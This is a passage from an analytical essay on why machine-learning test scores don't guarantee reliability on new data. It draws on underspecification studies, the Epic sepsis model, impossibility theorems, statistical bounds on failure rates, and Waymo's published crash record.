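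They call a training process underspecified if it can return many different models that all score about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. This set of models is called F*. Some models in F* may rely on an animal's shape, some on its fur and some on a mixture of fur and background. Because the process selects models only by their score, which one it returns depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which determines the starting values and the order of the examples.

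In one experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty image networks on the same data with the same code, changing only the random seed. The networks scored almost identically on the standard test, but their scores differed widely on blurred, pixelated or otherwise corrupted pictures. The team found the same thing in medical imaging, language processing and predictions from patient records.

Miller and colleagues trained models on the Camelyon17 tumour data. Those with 95 percent accuracy at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50 percent, or chance level, to 95 percent at the new one. The models differed in design as well as seed, but the spread remained when the team averaged each design over ten training runs. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and apparently some models depended on the stain. Pre-training on ImageNet did not help to predict which models did. Artificially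 varying the training images reduced the spread considerably but did not remove it.

The spread in accuracy between models at the new hospital is a separate problem from low accuracy, because it concerns predictability. Models that all learn the same shortcut fail in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious moles. Once somebody has noticed this, everybody who trained a model on similar pictures knows what to look for. With underspecification, models trained the same way can fail differently, so experience with one is a poor guide to another.

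Suppose, as an extreme case, that half of all training runs produced a model that is right 95 percent of the time at the new hospital, and the other half produced one that is right 50 percent of the time, no better than chance. A forecaster who knows the training procedure and data, and the model's score on familiar images, but not how the run turned out, can do no better than forecast 72.5 percent accuracy, though no installed model will perform at that level. The hospital can find out which kind of model it has by testing it on its own tissue samples. But if the maker retrains the model next year with a few more images and a new seed, the hospital has to test it again, even if the advertised score stays the same.

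If F* contains good models along with bad ones, developers can look for the good ones without giving up accuracy on familiar data. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which probe particular requirements. Developers can score subgroups separately, test on deliberately shifted data, or change one detail of an input, such as the name in a sentence, and check whether the answer wrongly changes. Each test checks for a weakness that somebody has already thought of. A hospital that knows about stains can test for them, but the models that pass may still differ in ways that first matter when it buys a new scanner.

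These experiments used networks that are small by current standards, and nobody would now train an image model from scratch for most tasks. However, the reasoning doesn't depend on size. It applies whenever several different rules would give the right answers on the examples, which is generally the case with finite data.

### Prediction models in hospitals

Medical researchers have run external validations for decades, on tools that doctors use. The best-known recent failure was a model meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors have to treat within hours. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record systems, had built the model into its software, and hundreds of hospitals were using it although few outsiders had checked it.

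In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, about 7 percent of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in the company's own documents. At the threshold the hospital used, the model raised an alert for 18 percent of all patients but missed two thirds of those with sepsis. About one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

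Part of the gap may come from how success was defined rather than from distribution shift. Researchers and companies define the onset of sepsis in different ways, and a model that learned to predict what doctors would bill for as sepsis will look worse against a clinical definition. Whether the model performs as required therefore depends partly on the definition used, though the cause of the gap made no difference to the patients in Michigan. The study covered one hospital system and an early version of the model, which Epic has since reworked.

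A careful buyer could at least ask about differences in equipment, billing and record-keeping between hospitals. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) studied a case with far fewer such differences. They trained models on data from five international trials of schizophrenia drugs to predict which patients would improve. Trial data are much tidier than hospital records because trials follow written protocols, select patients by explicit criteria and measure symptoms in standard ways. The models predicted well within the trial used to develop them, but did no better than chance on patients from the other trials. Training on several trials together didn't improve predictions for the one left out.

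Here even collecting data from more places did not help, at least with five. Different stages of the illness or different expectations among staff might explain the failure, but nothing in the trials' descriptions indicated that the predictions would be worthless outside them. The models may also have fitted the peculiarities of each trial because nothing recorded at the start of treatment predicts improvement very well anywhere. Unlike a tumour, which is already visible on the slide, a psychiatric outcome has to be predicted, and this is notoriously hard.

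Published failures are not a fair sample of medical models, and some models do perform well on new data. Several of the tumour classifiers kept their 95 percent at the new hospital, and the chest X-ray models at least kept their overall ranking in the fifth collection. But each success is also limited to the place and year in which it was observed. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) state the general conclusion in their title, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. Since patients and ways of measuring them vary with place and time, a good result in Leuven is some evidence about Boston and weaker evidence about Boston in five years. They want researchers to do more validation and to report how much performance varies from place to place, instead of calling a model "validated" after one test elsewhere.

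Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) go further in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*. A hospital needs to know whether a model works on its own patients, and a test in another city is only indirect evidence of that. They propose that each hospital test the model on its own records before using it and repeat the test at intervals, much as laboratories recalibrate their instruments. This would have revealed the sepsis model's poor performance in Michigan. It would also detect changes in performance caused by new seeds or new scanners, because it doesn't require anyone to know the cause.

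The main difficulty in checking a model against new data is the wait for outcomes. A model that estimates the risk of cancer within five years takes five years to check, and by then the hospital will be using another one. Even when outcomes are known quickly, it takes time to collect enough of them. A hospital with 10,000 admissions a year, 7 percent of them with sepsis, sees about 58 cases in a month and 700 in a year. If its model catches a third of the cases, the hospital can estimate that share to within 12 percentage points either way after a month, and to within about 3.5 points after a year. A small clinic may have too few cases for a precise estimate even after a long wait.

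Treatment also changes the outcomes. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would get worse if nobody acted, and the doctors' quick response prevents this in half of those 40. The records will then show 20 patients getting worse and 80 who look like false alarms. The model therefore looks less accurate when doctors respond well, and retraining it on these records will teach it that such patients are fairly safe. Alerts can also make a model look more accurate, by leading to tests that find a mild illness nobody would otherwise have recorded.

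A hospital can avoid some of this before release by running the model without showing anyone its alerts. After release, it would have to withhold alerts for some patients at random, which few doctors would accept for a model they believe in. The objection therefore limits the proposal to outcomes that come quickly and that treatment can't disguise, such as biopsy results. For other outcomes, recurring validation can detect a change more easily than it can establish how good the model is. In either case, the evidence concerns patients the hospital has already treated.

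### Which scores carried over, and who could have known

Nobody can say in what fraction of deployments a test score carries over, because these studies cover only the shifts for which somebody happened to have data. The results do suggest roughly which shifts do the most damage. When people repeat the original collection, or the same kind of image comes from a later year, absolute accuracy usually falls but the ranking of models usually holds. Across hospitals, the results range from almost no loss to accuracy no better than guessing. When the correlation behind a shortcut reverses, the ranking of models can reverse too. A strict reading of premise 2 is therefore too pessimistic about many ordinary changes, because an existing test score is still a useful guide to which model to choose. The results do support the premise if it means only that a score doesn't guarantee a level of performance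 elsewhere, since the best model lost almost eleven points on even the most careful copy of ImageNet.

Specialists could have foreseen some of the failures. A radiologist who looked through the lung X-rays would have noticed the chest tubes, and a pathologist could have warned that laboratories stain tissue differently. This knowledge comes from outside the dataset, and it is the best argument for including specialists on the validation team. It would have been less useful for predicting how badly the models would do. Everyone knew that the wildlife cameras were in new places and that the tumour slides came from a new hospital, but nobody could have predicted from this that the pre-trained wildlife models' scores would mostly fall along a line while the tumour models' scores would spread over 45 percentage points. Miller and colleagues explained the pixel-noise results only after seeing the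 plot.

With the tumour slides, expert knowledge could at best have given a developer reason to worry. The developer still couldn't have told the good models from the bad ones, because all of them had learned from the same kind of slides and scored the same 95 percent.

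## Why development data alone cannot settle behaviour on new inputs

Premise 5 of the argument against guarantees is that nothing anyone can compute from development data alone settles how a system will behave on inputs those data leave out. So even a cleverer analysis of the old tumour slides would not have shown the developer which models would fail at the new hospital. Unlike the other premises, this one has a short mathematical proof.

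### Two worlds with the same daytime images

Suppose a company has trained a pedestrian detector, f, on daytime images and wants to know how accurate it will be at night. Imagine two worlds, A and B, with the same images in the same proportions and the same correct answers for the daytime images. In world A, the correct answer to every night image is the one f gives, and in world B it is the opposite, so f's night accuracy is 1 in world A and 0 in world B.

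The company can use any procedure to turn its development data into an estimate, a, of the night accuracy. It can train a thousand more networks or study every parameter of f. But all its data are daytime images, which are identical in both worlds, so it gets the same a in both. Since a lies between 0 and 1,

|a − 1| + |a − 0| = 1,

and at least one of the two errors is 1/2 or more. An estimate of 0.95, for example, is off by 0.05 in world A and by 0.95 in world B.

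If the procedure involves chance, such as a random sample of images, a can vary, but its probability distribution is the same in both worlds. Each possible value of a is wrong by at least a half in one world or the other, so in at least one world the procedure is wrong by at least a half with a probability of 1/2 or more. Collecting more daytime images doesn't help, because the proof works for any number of them. If the company reports an interval instead of a single figure, the interval has to run from 0 to 1 to be correct in both worlds.

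The same reasoning applies when the two worlds are less extreme. If the night accuracy is p in one world and q in the other, the estimate is wrong by at least |p − q|/2 in one of them. With accuracies of 95 and 65 percent, that is an error of at least 15 percentage points.

### No free lunch

In the 1990s the computer scientist David Wolpert proved a related set of results, the no-free-lunch theorems, about learning rather than estimating accuracy. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains them with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. If someone has tried six kinds, there are four possibilities for whether the other two are tasty. Any pair of predictions is completely right in one of them, half right in two and completely wrong in one.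 Averaged over the four, every learning algorithm has an error of 1/2 on the untried kinds, even one that predicts the opposite of whatever pattern it has found.

Wolpert's general version averages errors on inputs outside the training set over all possible relations between inputs and answers, weighted equally. He concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. By this standard, choosing the model that does best on held-out data is no better justified than choosing the one that does worst.

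Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the equal weights. If every untried kind of oatmeal is as likely to be tasty as not, whatever the kinds already tried were like, nobody can learn anything from experience, and unsurprisingly all algorithms do equally badly. Wolpert argued that anyone who prefers other weights has to justify them, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he never justified the equal ones.

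For every algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. In one textbook version, an algorithm that sees no more than half of the possible inputs has an expected error above 1/4 in some situation where another algorithm makes no errors. This is true even when the i.i.d. assumption holds, and it doesn't depend on how likely each situation is. Every algorithm therefore has to favour some patterns over others, and the data can't determine which it should favour.

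The two-worlds proof doesn't involve weights either. It requires only that both worlds are possible given what the company knows.

### A bound with one unknown term

If deployment resembles development closely enough, it should be possible to limit how much the error can grow. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known limit of this kind. For a task with two possible answers, and leaving aside the corrections for finite samples, it is

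error in use ≤ error in development + d + λ.

Let H be the family of classifiers that the developers choose from. The distance d measures how much the deployment inputs differ from the development inputs, relative to H. Two classifiers in H may disagree on a larger share of one set of inputs than of the other, and d is the largest such gap for any pair. The term λ (lambda) is the smallest sum of development error and deployment error that any single classifier in H can achieve.

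To prove the bound, let g be the classifier that achieves λ. Whenever f is wrong in use, either g is wrong too or the two disagree. So the error of f in use is at most the error of g in use plus their rate of disagreement there. That rate is at most d higher than their rate of disagreement in development, which is at most the sum of their errors in development, because they can disagree on an input only if at least one of them is wrong about it. Adding these terms gives the bound. For example, if f has an error of 3 percent in development, d is 5 percent and λ is 4 percent, the error of f in use is at most 12 percent.

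Developers can estimate d from unlabelled inputs, but not λ, because λ includes the errors of g in use, and counting those requires the correct answers. As an extreme example, suppose every daytime image shows a pedestrian and H contains only two classifiers, "always yes" and "always no". These disagree on every image, day or night, so d is 0. If every night image shows a pedestrian too, λ is 0. If none does, λ is 1, and the bound is useless. The daytime data and the unlabelled night images could be the same in both cases.

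The bound is therefore a conditional guarantee, and a developer with no labels from deployment has to assume a value for λ. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, also from 2010, Ben-David and other colleagues showed that no method for learning from labelled development data and unlabelled deployment inputs, known as domain adaptation, can avoid such assumptions. They considered the assumptions that d is small, that λ is small, and that the shift is a covariate shift, meaning that each input keeps its correct answer. Covariate shift with only one of the other two does not guarantee success for any method.

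The examples above illustrate both halves of this result. Worlds A and B each involve a covariate shift, and λ is 0 if H includes a classifier that is right by day and by night. The company still can't find that classifier, because the night images are too different from the daytime ones. The "always yes" example also involves a covariate shift, and d is 0, but λ could be 0 or 1.

### Deployment inputs without answers

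A company that has started recording at night has more than development data, even if the recordings are unlabelled. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) examines when such recordings are enough to estimate a model's accuracy. It assumes that the developer has perfect knowledge of the development distribution and of how often each input occurs in deployment. It proves that this knowledge determines the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if it also determines P_use(y|x), the probability that each answer is correct for a given input. In general, finding out how accurate a classifier is in use is therefore as hard as finding the best classifier for that setting.

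Developers can fill this gap by making assumptions about the shift. Under label shift, or under covariate shift without novel inputs, they can calculate the new accuracy by reweighting their old results. But they have to know which of the two has occurred, and Garg and colleagues show that developers may be unable to tell from the unlabelled inputs.

At its original hospital, the pneumonia model flagged 34 percent of X-rays, and 79 percent of those flags were correct. Suppose it flags 12.4 percent at a new clinic, where staff can observe only the flags. If the only change is that fewer of the clinic's patients have pneumonia (label shift), about 22 percent of the flags are correct. If flagged X-rays are less common but each is as likely as before to come from a patient with pneumonia (covariate shift), 79 percent are still correct. The clinic cannot tell these cases apart from its record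 of flags, although a doctor would treat a flag very differently in each.

Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method for estimating a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data from its confidence in its answers. Suppose a model gets 90 percent of its validation images right. The method finds the level that the model's confidence exceeds on 90 percent of all the validation images, say 0.7. If its confidence exceeds 0.7 on only 78 percent of the new images, the method estimates an accuracy of 78 percent on them. On a range of image and text datasets, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

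This is useful for a company that can't afford labels, but Garg and colleagues state that their method, like any other, must fail for some shifts. The night images and f's confidence in its answers are the same in worlds A and B, so the method returns the same estimate in both. A more ordinary risk is that f will be overconfident at night, which would make the method overestimate its accuracy. Scorzato (2024) notes in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* that the usual confidence score of a neural network tends to become more overconfident the further an input is from the training data.

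### Are the other worlds too contrived to matter?

Engineers don't worry about world B, because people don't vanish after sunset, and a theorem that counts such a world as a possibility may seem irrelevant to actual roads. Similar inputs usually have similar answers. The causes that make a pedestrian look like a pedestrian, such as the shape of a human body, are the same by day and night. Model rankings also often hold on a new dataset, which would be a strange coincidence if anything could happen outside the development data.

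Sterkenburg and Grünwald provide a more careful version of this objection. They argue that people who use standard learning algorithms don't need to believe in some general principle that nature is friendly to learning. They give the algorithm data together with a model, such as a family H of classifiers, which expresses what they assume about the problem at hand. The algorithm then has a justification relative to that model. Consider the simple method of choosing the classifier in H with the fewest errors on n training examples. Under the i.i.d. assumption, its expected error exceeds that of the best classifier in H by at most

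√(ln|H| / (2n)),

where |H| is the number of classifiers. With a million classifiers and 10,000 examples, this is about 2.6 percentage points. Choosing the classifier with the most errors leads to the worst one in H just as surely. It is therefore wrong to claim that sensible and perverse methods are equally justified.

This is a good answer to Wolpert, but the guarantee is conditional, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't claim otherwise. The 2.6 points depend on the i.i.d. assumption, which they think researchers can relax only a little. The model also has to be justified on other grounds. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise concludes that an algorithm can be justified relative to a model, but that no model has an absolute justification.

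An assumption of regularity also has to be fairly specific before it yields a numerical bound on error. A company might assume that its pedestrian detector's error rate rises by at most one percentage point each time the light halves. An overcast day is roughly a thousand times brighter than a street lit by lamps, which is about ten halvings, so the error rate at night would be at most about ten points higher than by day. The company can check its assumption between noon and late afternoon, but it doesn't know whether the limit still holds in the dark, where the camera's electronic noise may begin to hide pedestrians.

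Some methods are designed to use causal regularities. Invariant risk minimisation, for example, trains a model on data from several environments and keeps only the features that predict the answer equally well in all of them. If cows stand on grass in one set of photographs and on sand in another, the model should learn to ignore the ground. Spelda and Stritecky point out in *Human Induction in Machine Learning* that this works only if new environments vary within the limits of the old ones. Calling the remaining features causal doesn't remove this assumption, because developers still have to infer from past cases that they have found the true causes and that these will continue to operate.

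The proof also works with worlds less strange than B. Suppose the night accuracy of f is 95 percent in a town where street lamps light the pavements well, and 65 percent in a town where headlamps light only a person's legs. Both towns are ordinary, and the correct answers follow the same rule in both. If a company has only daytime images and can't tell from them which town it will be working in, any single estimate it makes of night accuracy will be wrong by at least 15 percentage points in one of the towns.

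It would be sensible for the company to send someone to look at the street lamps, and this is compatible with premise 5, which is about what follows from development data alone. The inspection can rule out some of the possible worlds, and any guarantee then depends on having ruled out the right ones.

### Bridges, drugs and human drivers

A more serious objection is that the argument applies to far more than learned systems. In the eighteenth century David Hume argued that neither logic nor experience justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. There is no contradiction in supposing that bread, which has always nourished people, will poison them tomorrow, and appealing to the past success of such expectations already assumes that the past is a guide to the future. If this problem of induction is the only reason a learned system can't be guaranteed, then bridges, drugs and human drivers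 can't be guaranteed either, yet people rely on them every day.

This is correct as a point of logic. Scorzato emphasises that traditional science has no assumption-free guarantees either. Infinitely many theories fit any set of measurements, and physicists tested Newton's laws for more than two centuries before finding that the laws don't always hold. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also conclude that a complete justification of what a machine has learned leads back to Hume's original problem.

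The philosopher Elliott Sober replied to Hume that different inductions rest on different particular assumptions, rather than all resting on the assumption that nature is uniform. People may have tested some of these assumptions much better than others. This makes the comparison with bridges more informative, because we can ask whether the assumptions behind a pedestrian detector are worse supported than those behind a bridge, a drug or a driver. There are four likely reasons to think they are.

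Bridges rest on tested physical theory. An engineer can calculate how a new bridge will respond to a load it has never carried, using laws also tested on ships, cranes and buildings. Newton's laws are inexact, but the error hardly matters to a bridge builder, since the relativistic correction to the momentum of a lorry at 100 kilometres an hour is about four parts in a quadrillion. Scorzato finds that scientific theories and neural networks face largely the same sources of error, but that networks have far more adjustable parameters. A sufficiently large network can fit all the existing data together with almost any further prediction, so its fit to the data is weak support for its other predictions.

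Theory doesn't protect engineers from effects they leave out. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in a moderate gale in 1940, four months after it opened. Its designers had allowed for the steady pressure of much stronger winds, but not for the twisting motion that destroyed it. The difference is still real for bridges, but it is much smaller for drugs, because doctors often prescribe them without a good theory of how they work. Aspirin had been on sale for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain.

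The lack of a written specification is a weaker reason, because conventional programs can fail badly too. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) cites the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses. Drugs and human drivers also have no specification of how they will respond in every case, so the lack of one can't be what sets learned systems apart from them.

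The third reason is that human failures resemble one another. A driving test lasts less than an hour and would be very poor evidence on its own, but the candidate is human, and there are records of how often millions of other people crash and how tiredness, alcohol and phones affect their driving. Two networks trained in the same way, however, can fail differently on unfamiliar images, so experience with one network is less informative about the next.

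Experience with one copy of a network, however, is excellent evidence about other copies, though they may all fail at once. Drugs can fail in the same way, because every tablet contains the same molecule. Thalidomide, for example, harmed thousands of babies in many countries in the late 1950s and early 1960s before doctors recognised the cause. The comparison with human drivers is therefore sound, at least for newly trained networks, but the comparison with drugs is not.

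People often notice when a situation is strange. A driver who sees something unfamiliar on the road can slow down without knowing what it is. Neural networks, however, can be extremely confident when they are wrong. Scorzato mentions images that a network misclassifies with a stated confidence above 99 percent, even though people can't tell them apart from images it classifies correctly. The difference is one of degree, because drivers still go too fast in fog and engineers can add detectors for unfamiliar inputs, though these detectors have limits too. The ability to notice unfamiliar situations is also not necessary for justified trust, since we can justifiably trust a bridge, which can't notice anything.

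The argument against unconditional guarantees applies to everything, including bridges, drugs and human drivers. But predictions about bridges can rely on structural mechanics, predictions about drugs on shared human biology, and predictions about drivers on long experience with other drivers. The pedestrian detector has no equivalent of any of these, so a higher standard of evidence is reasonable for such systems.

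### Two accounts of justified reliance

People can often use a system without knowing how reliable it is. Scorzato observes that if a network suggests new drugs and a laboratory tests each one, the test has to be reliable, but the network only has to be helpful. Nobody can check a self-driving car's decisions this way while it is moving. Philosophers have proposed different accounts of what could justify relying on such a system.

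The philosopher Durán defends computational reliabilism, the view that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces true outputs most of the time. In an earlier manuscript, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, he based this justification on the frequency of good outputs. He now prefers to speak of the algorithm's propensity, its tendency to give good outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't arisen yet.

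Nobody can observe a propensity directly, so Durán looks for reliability indicators. Some are technical, such as validation results, error handling and tests on shifted data. Others concern the system's connection to science, including whether experts helped build it and whether its categories make sense given established knowledge. The rest are social, including debate and replication by other researchers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes the social indicators as institutional practices that let people audit a system, contest its results and correct it over time.

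Durán's main example shows why he doesn't rely on test scores alone. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It achieved an AUROC of 0.954. When they gave the photographs random labels and trained it again, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggested that the original result wasn't just overfitting. Durán argues that the result still doesn't justify any belief about whether someone is a criminal, because being a criminal depends on laws and social conditions that can't be seen in a face. Recognizing this problem takes knowledge from outside the dataset, so testing on a random split of the photographs could not have revealed it.

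Durán doesn't claim that his indicators provide "absolute assurances", and he accepts that an algorithm may be reliable in only one context. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States (though he notes reports that IBM's claims were exaggerated). In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of Watson's recommendations matched those of local doctors.

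Grote and colleagues also object that several of the indicators presuppose well-ordered practices, in which experts already know how to judge a tool and when to trust it. Machine learning is disrupting such practices in medicine, science and the courts, so computational reliabilism may presuppose the understanding it was meant to provide.

Suppose the company releases f for use at night. By Durán's definition, its engineers are justified in believing the detector's answers in world A but not in world B, although they have the same data and have done the same work in both. This is a familiar consequence of theories that make justification depend on facts outside a person's knowledge. The definition may be acceptable as an account of what justification is, but it doesn't help the engineers decide whether to release f. They need the indicators for that, and only indicators that use information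 from outside the daytime images can help them tell the worlds apart.

Spelda and Stritecky are more pessimistic about reliability. They point out that any argument that a new setting will resemble the old one itself relies on induction. They think this circularity matters most in "elsewheres" that nobody can check, such as the climate of the distant past, and in places where adversaries keep changing the data. They argue that in these cases people can justify a method only as optimal, meaning that no available alternative does better.

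They rely on a strategy from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, which he calls meta-induction. It combines the predictions of m competing methods in a weighted average, with more weight for those that have succeeded more often. After n rounds, a method with total success S has the weight e^(ηS), where η = √(8 ln m / (n + 1)). Suppose that after eight rounds one of two methods has scored 7 points and the other 4. The better one then has about ten times the weight of the other. When scores range from 0 to 1 and meet a technical condition on how the loss behaves under averaging, the strategy's average success falls short of the best method's by at most

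1.78 × √(ln m / n).

With ten methods, this is about 27 percentage points after 100 rounds, 8.5 after 1,000 and 2.7 after 10,000. The result holds for any sequence of events, even one that an adversary has chosen, so it does not require the i.i.d. assumption.

However, the guarantee is only relative to the best available method. If the best of ten detectors finds 60 percent of pedestrians at night, the strategy will eventually do about as well, which is not nearly good enough for a car. With ten methods, the bound is also uninformative for the first seven rounds, because it allows a shortfall of more than 100 percentage points. The guarantee also depends on learning the correct answers after each round. Spelda and Stritecky acknowledge that delayed results increase the losses in the meantime. When the question is about the distant past, the results may never arrive, and people have to rely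 on what they know of the present.

They recommend public records of how models perform, which would help a company choose between detectors once enough people have used them at night. But the company can't tell from the method's optimality whether even the best detector is safe enough for its first night on the road. Durán's indicators are fallible but more useful for that decision, because engineers can examine the street lamps and the camera before the first car goes out.

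## How much testing a low failure rate requires

Suppose the engineers find nothing wrong with the street lamps or the camera, and future nights will resemble the nights they tested on. Missing data is then no longer a concern, but the company still has to show that dangerous failures are rare. The rarer they must be, the more testing this takes.

### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, it completes n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how large p could plausibly be after a flawless run, set this probability to 5 percent:

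(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

If n trials produce no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A spam filter that made no mistakes on 10,000 emails would have a bound of 0.03 percent. This bound is much tighter than the margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

The rule also works for hours or miles, if failures occur independently and at a constant rate. The Business Times' *Singapore autonomous vehicles complete 35,600 rides accident-free in 9M 2026* (2026) reported that self-driving passenger vehicles in Singapore had covered 189,300 kilometres in nine months without an accident that hurt anyone. By the rule of three, their true rate could be as high as about 16 such accidents per million kilometres, more than forty times the 0.37 per million for human drivers in Singapore in 2025. Lowering the bound to 0.37 would require about 8 million kilometres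 without such an accident, or about twenty years of driving at the most recent quarter's pace.

A good system can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is half the permitted one, it has only a 22 percent chance of completing the required trials without a failure. At a tenth of the permitted rate, the chance is 74 percent. A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the testers need almost 60 percent more trials.

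### Billions of hours, hundreds of millions of miles

Aviation authorities expect a fault that could destroy an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, both published in 1993, examined whether anyone could show that software meets this standard by running it. By the rule of three, showing it with 95% confidence takes about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years for one unit. Ten thousand units running in parallel would need 34 years, and nobody could change the software during that time.

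Littlewood and Strigini also looked at what a flawless run says about the future. If someone starts with no opinion about the failure rate (treating all rates as equally likely) and then sees t hours without a failure, the probability of another s hours without one is

t / (t + s).

After 1,000 good hours, there is only an even chance of 1,000 more.

Airliners are extremely safe all the same. The National Academies cite a fatality risk for commercial jets of 0.11 per million flights in 2022. At that rate, someone who flew once a day could expect to fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. To establish this level of safety, manufacturers supplement test flights by testing the parts and calculating how often they will fail together. If two independent control channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli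 object that this calculation can't be used for software, because programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Two networks trained on similar photographs are likely to do so too.

Cars have to meet a much lower standard. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that self-driving cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years. Estimating the rate to within 20 percent, instead of just setting an upper limit on it, would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate requires data on nearly a hundred deaths.

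The human rate has also varied, from roughly 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At 1.4, about 214 million miles would be enough.

### Events of a kind nobody has seen

A test run without failures gives little evidence about how a system will handle situations that did not occur in the run. While breaking German codes in the Second World War, Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed a simple way to estimate how often such situations will arise.

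Suppose a company has recorded N events on the road and sorted them into kinds, and that n₁ of these kinds occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next event will be of a new kind is

n₁ / N.

The chance that the next event will be of a new kind is about n₁/N, where n₁ is the number of kinds that occurred exactly once and N is the number of recorded events. The events with no match among the others are those whose kind occurred exactly once, so n₁/N is the share of recorded events that would have been new if all the others had been seen first. If 1,000 kinds occurred exactly once among 100,000 events, the next event has about a 1 percent chance of being of a new kind.

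The weaker form of Premise 4, that nobody can tell from the data how often missing kinds of events will occur, needs a qualification. If future events come independently from the same distribution as the recorded ones, people can estimate that frequency quite well. They can't tell from the estimate what the new events will be or how much harm they will do. The estimate also depends on how finely people sort events into kinds, and it doesn't cover a kind of vehicle that goes on sale next year.

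Koopman argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that fixing a system's response to each surprise found in testing may hardly help. Imagine two cities in which a car meets a situation it can't handle once every 10,000 miles. In the first city there are ten kinds of such situation, each occurring once every 100,000 miles. In the second there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every billion miles. After a million miles of testing in either city, the developers have seen about a hundred surprises. In the first city these almost certainly include all ten kinds, and once the developers fix them the surprises stop. In the second city the hundred surprises are probably all different, and fixing them all lowers the rate by a tenth of a percent. Even after 100 million miles, the developers would have eliminated less than 10 percent of the surprises.

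The second distribution has a heavy tail, in which very many rare kinds together make up a large share of events. Developers can use the Good-Turing estimate to find out which city they are in. In the first city, hardly any kind of surprise occurs only once in the million miles, while in the second nearly every kind does.

Koopman's argument assumes that each fix covers only one kind of surprise. If retraining on one oddly shaped vehicle also improves the response to a hundred others, the rate falls faster. A car may also safely handle a situation that its developers never saw, for instance by slowing down. This kind of reasoning can't establish how heavy the tail of *harmful* surprises is, and it probably differs between systems.

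### Rare errors that do the most harm

Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, criticise average accuracy because it gives every example and every error the same weight, whether a vision system has misidentified a can on the street or missed a pedestrian. An accuracy of 99 percent can therefore hide severe weaknesses in the other 1 percent.

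Suppose a child in the road appears in one image out of 10,000. A detector that misses every such child loses only a hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy, and a random test set of 10,000 images has a 37 percent chance of containing no such image. To show that the detector misses fewer than 1 percent of these children, developers would have to test it on 300 images of them without an error, which would require collecting about three million random images. Staging 300 scenes with dummies would be far cheaper, but the developers would then have to assume that the dummies resemble real children in every way that affects the detector.

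Rostamzadeh and colleagues, borrowing from software engineering, similarly recommend that developers write test cases for unusual situations, rank them by how much harm a failure would do, and also test the model together with the components around it. This is good advice, but their hope that such tests can provide strong guarantees seems too optimistic, because in Koopman's second city any list of test cases would cover only a small part of the total.

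### Waymo's 271 million miles

All this might suggest that nobody could ever have good statistical evidence for the safety of a learned system on public roads. Waymo's record is the best reason to think otherwise. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas, and Waymo publishes how often they crash compared with people:

| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
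|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| An airbag opening in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

Waymo had 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 86 percent fewer that injured cyclists and 82 percent fewer that injured motorcyclists. It had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end crashes, which now make up about half of its injury crashes.

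The counts come from reports that companies must file with the US road-safety regulator, and they include crashes that other people caused. The benchmark comes from police reports on human drivers in the same counties, leaving out freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injuries to account for the roughly 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent, instead of 82. The figures for serious injuries and airbags have no such correction.

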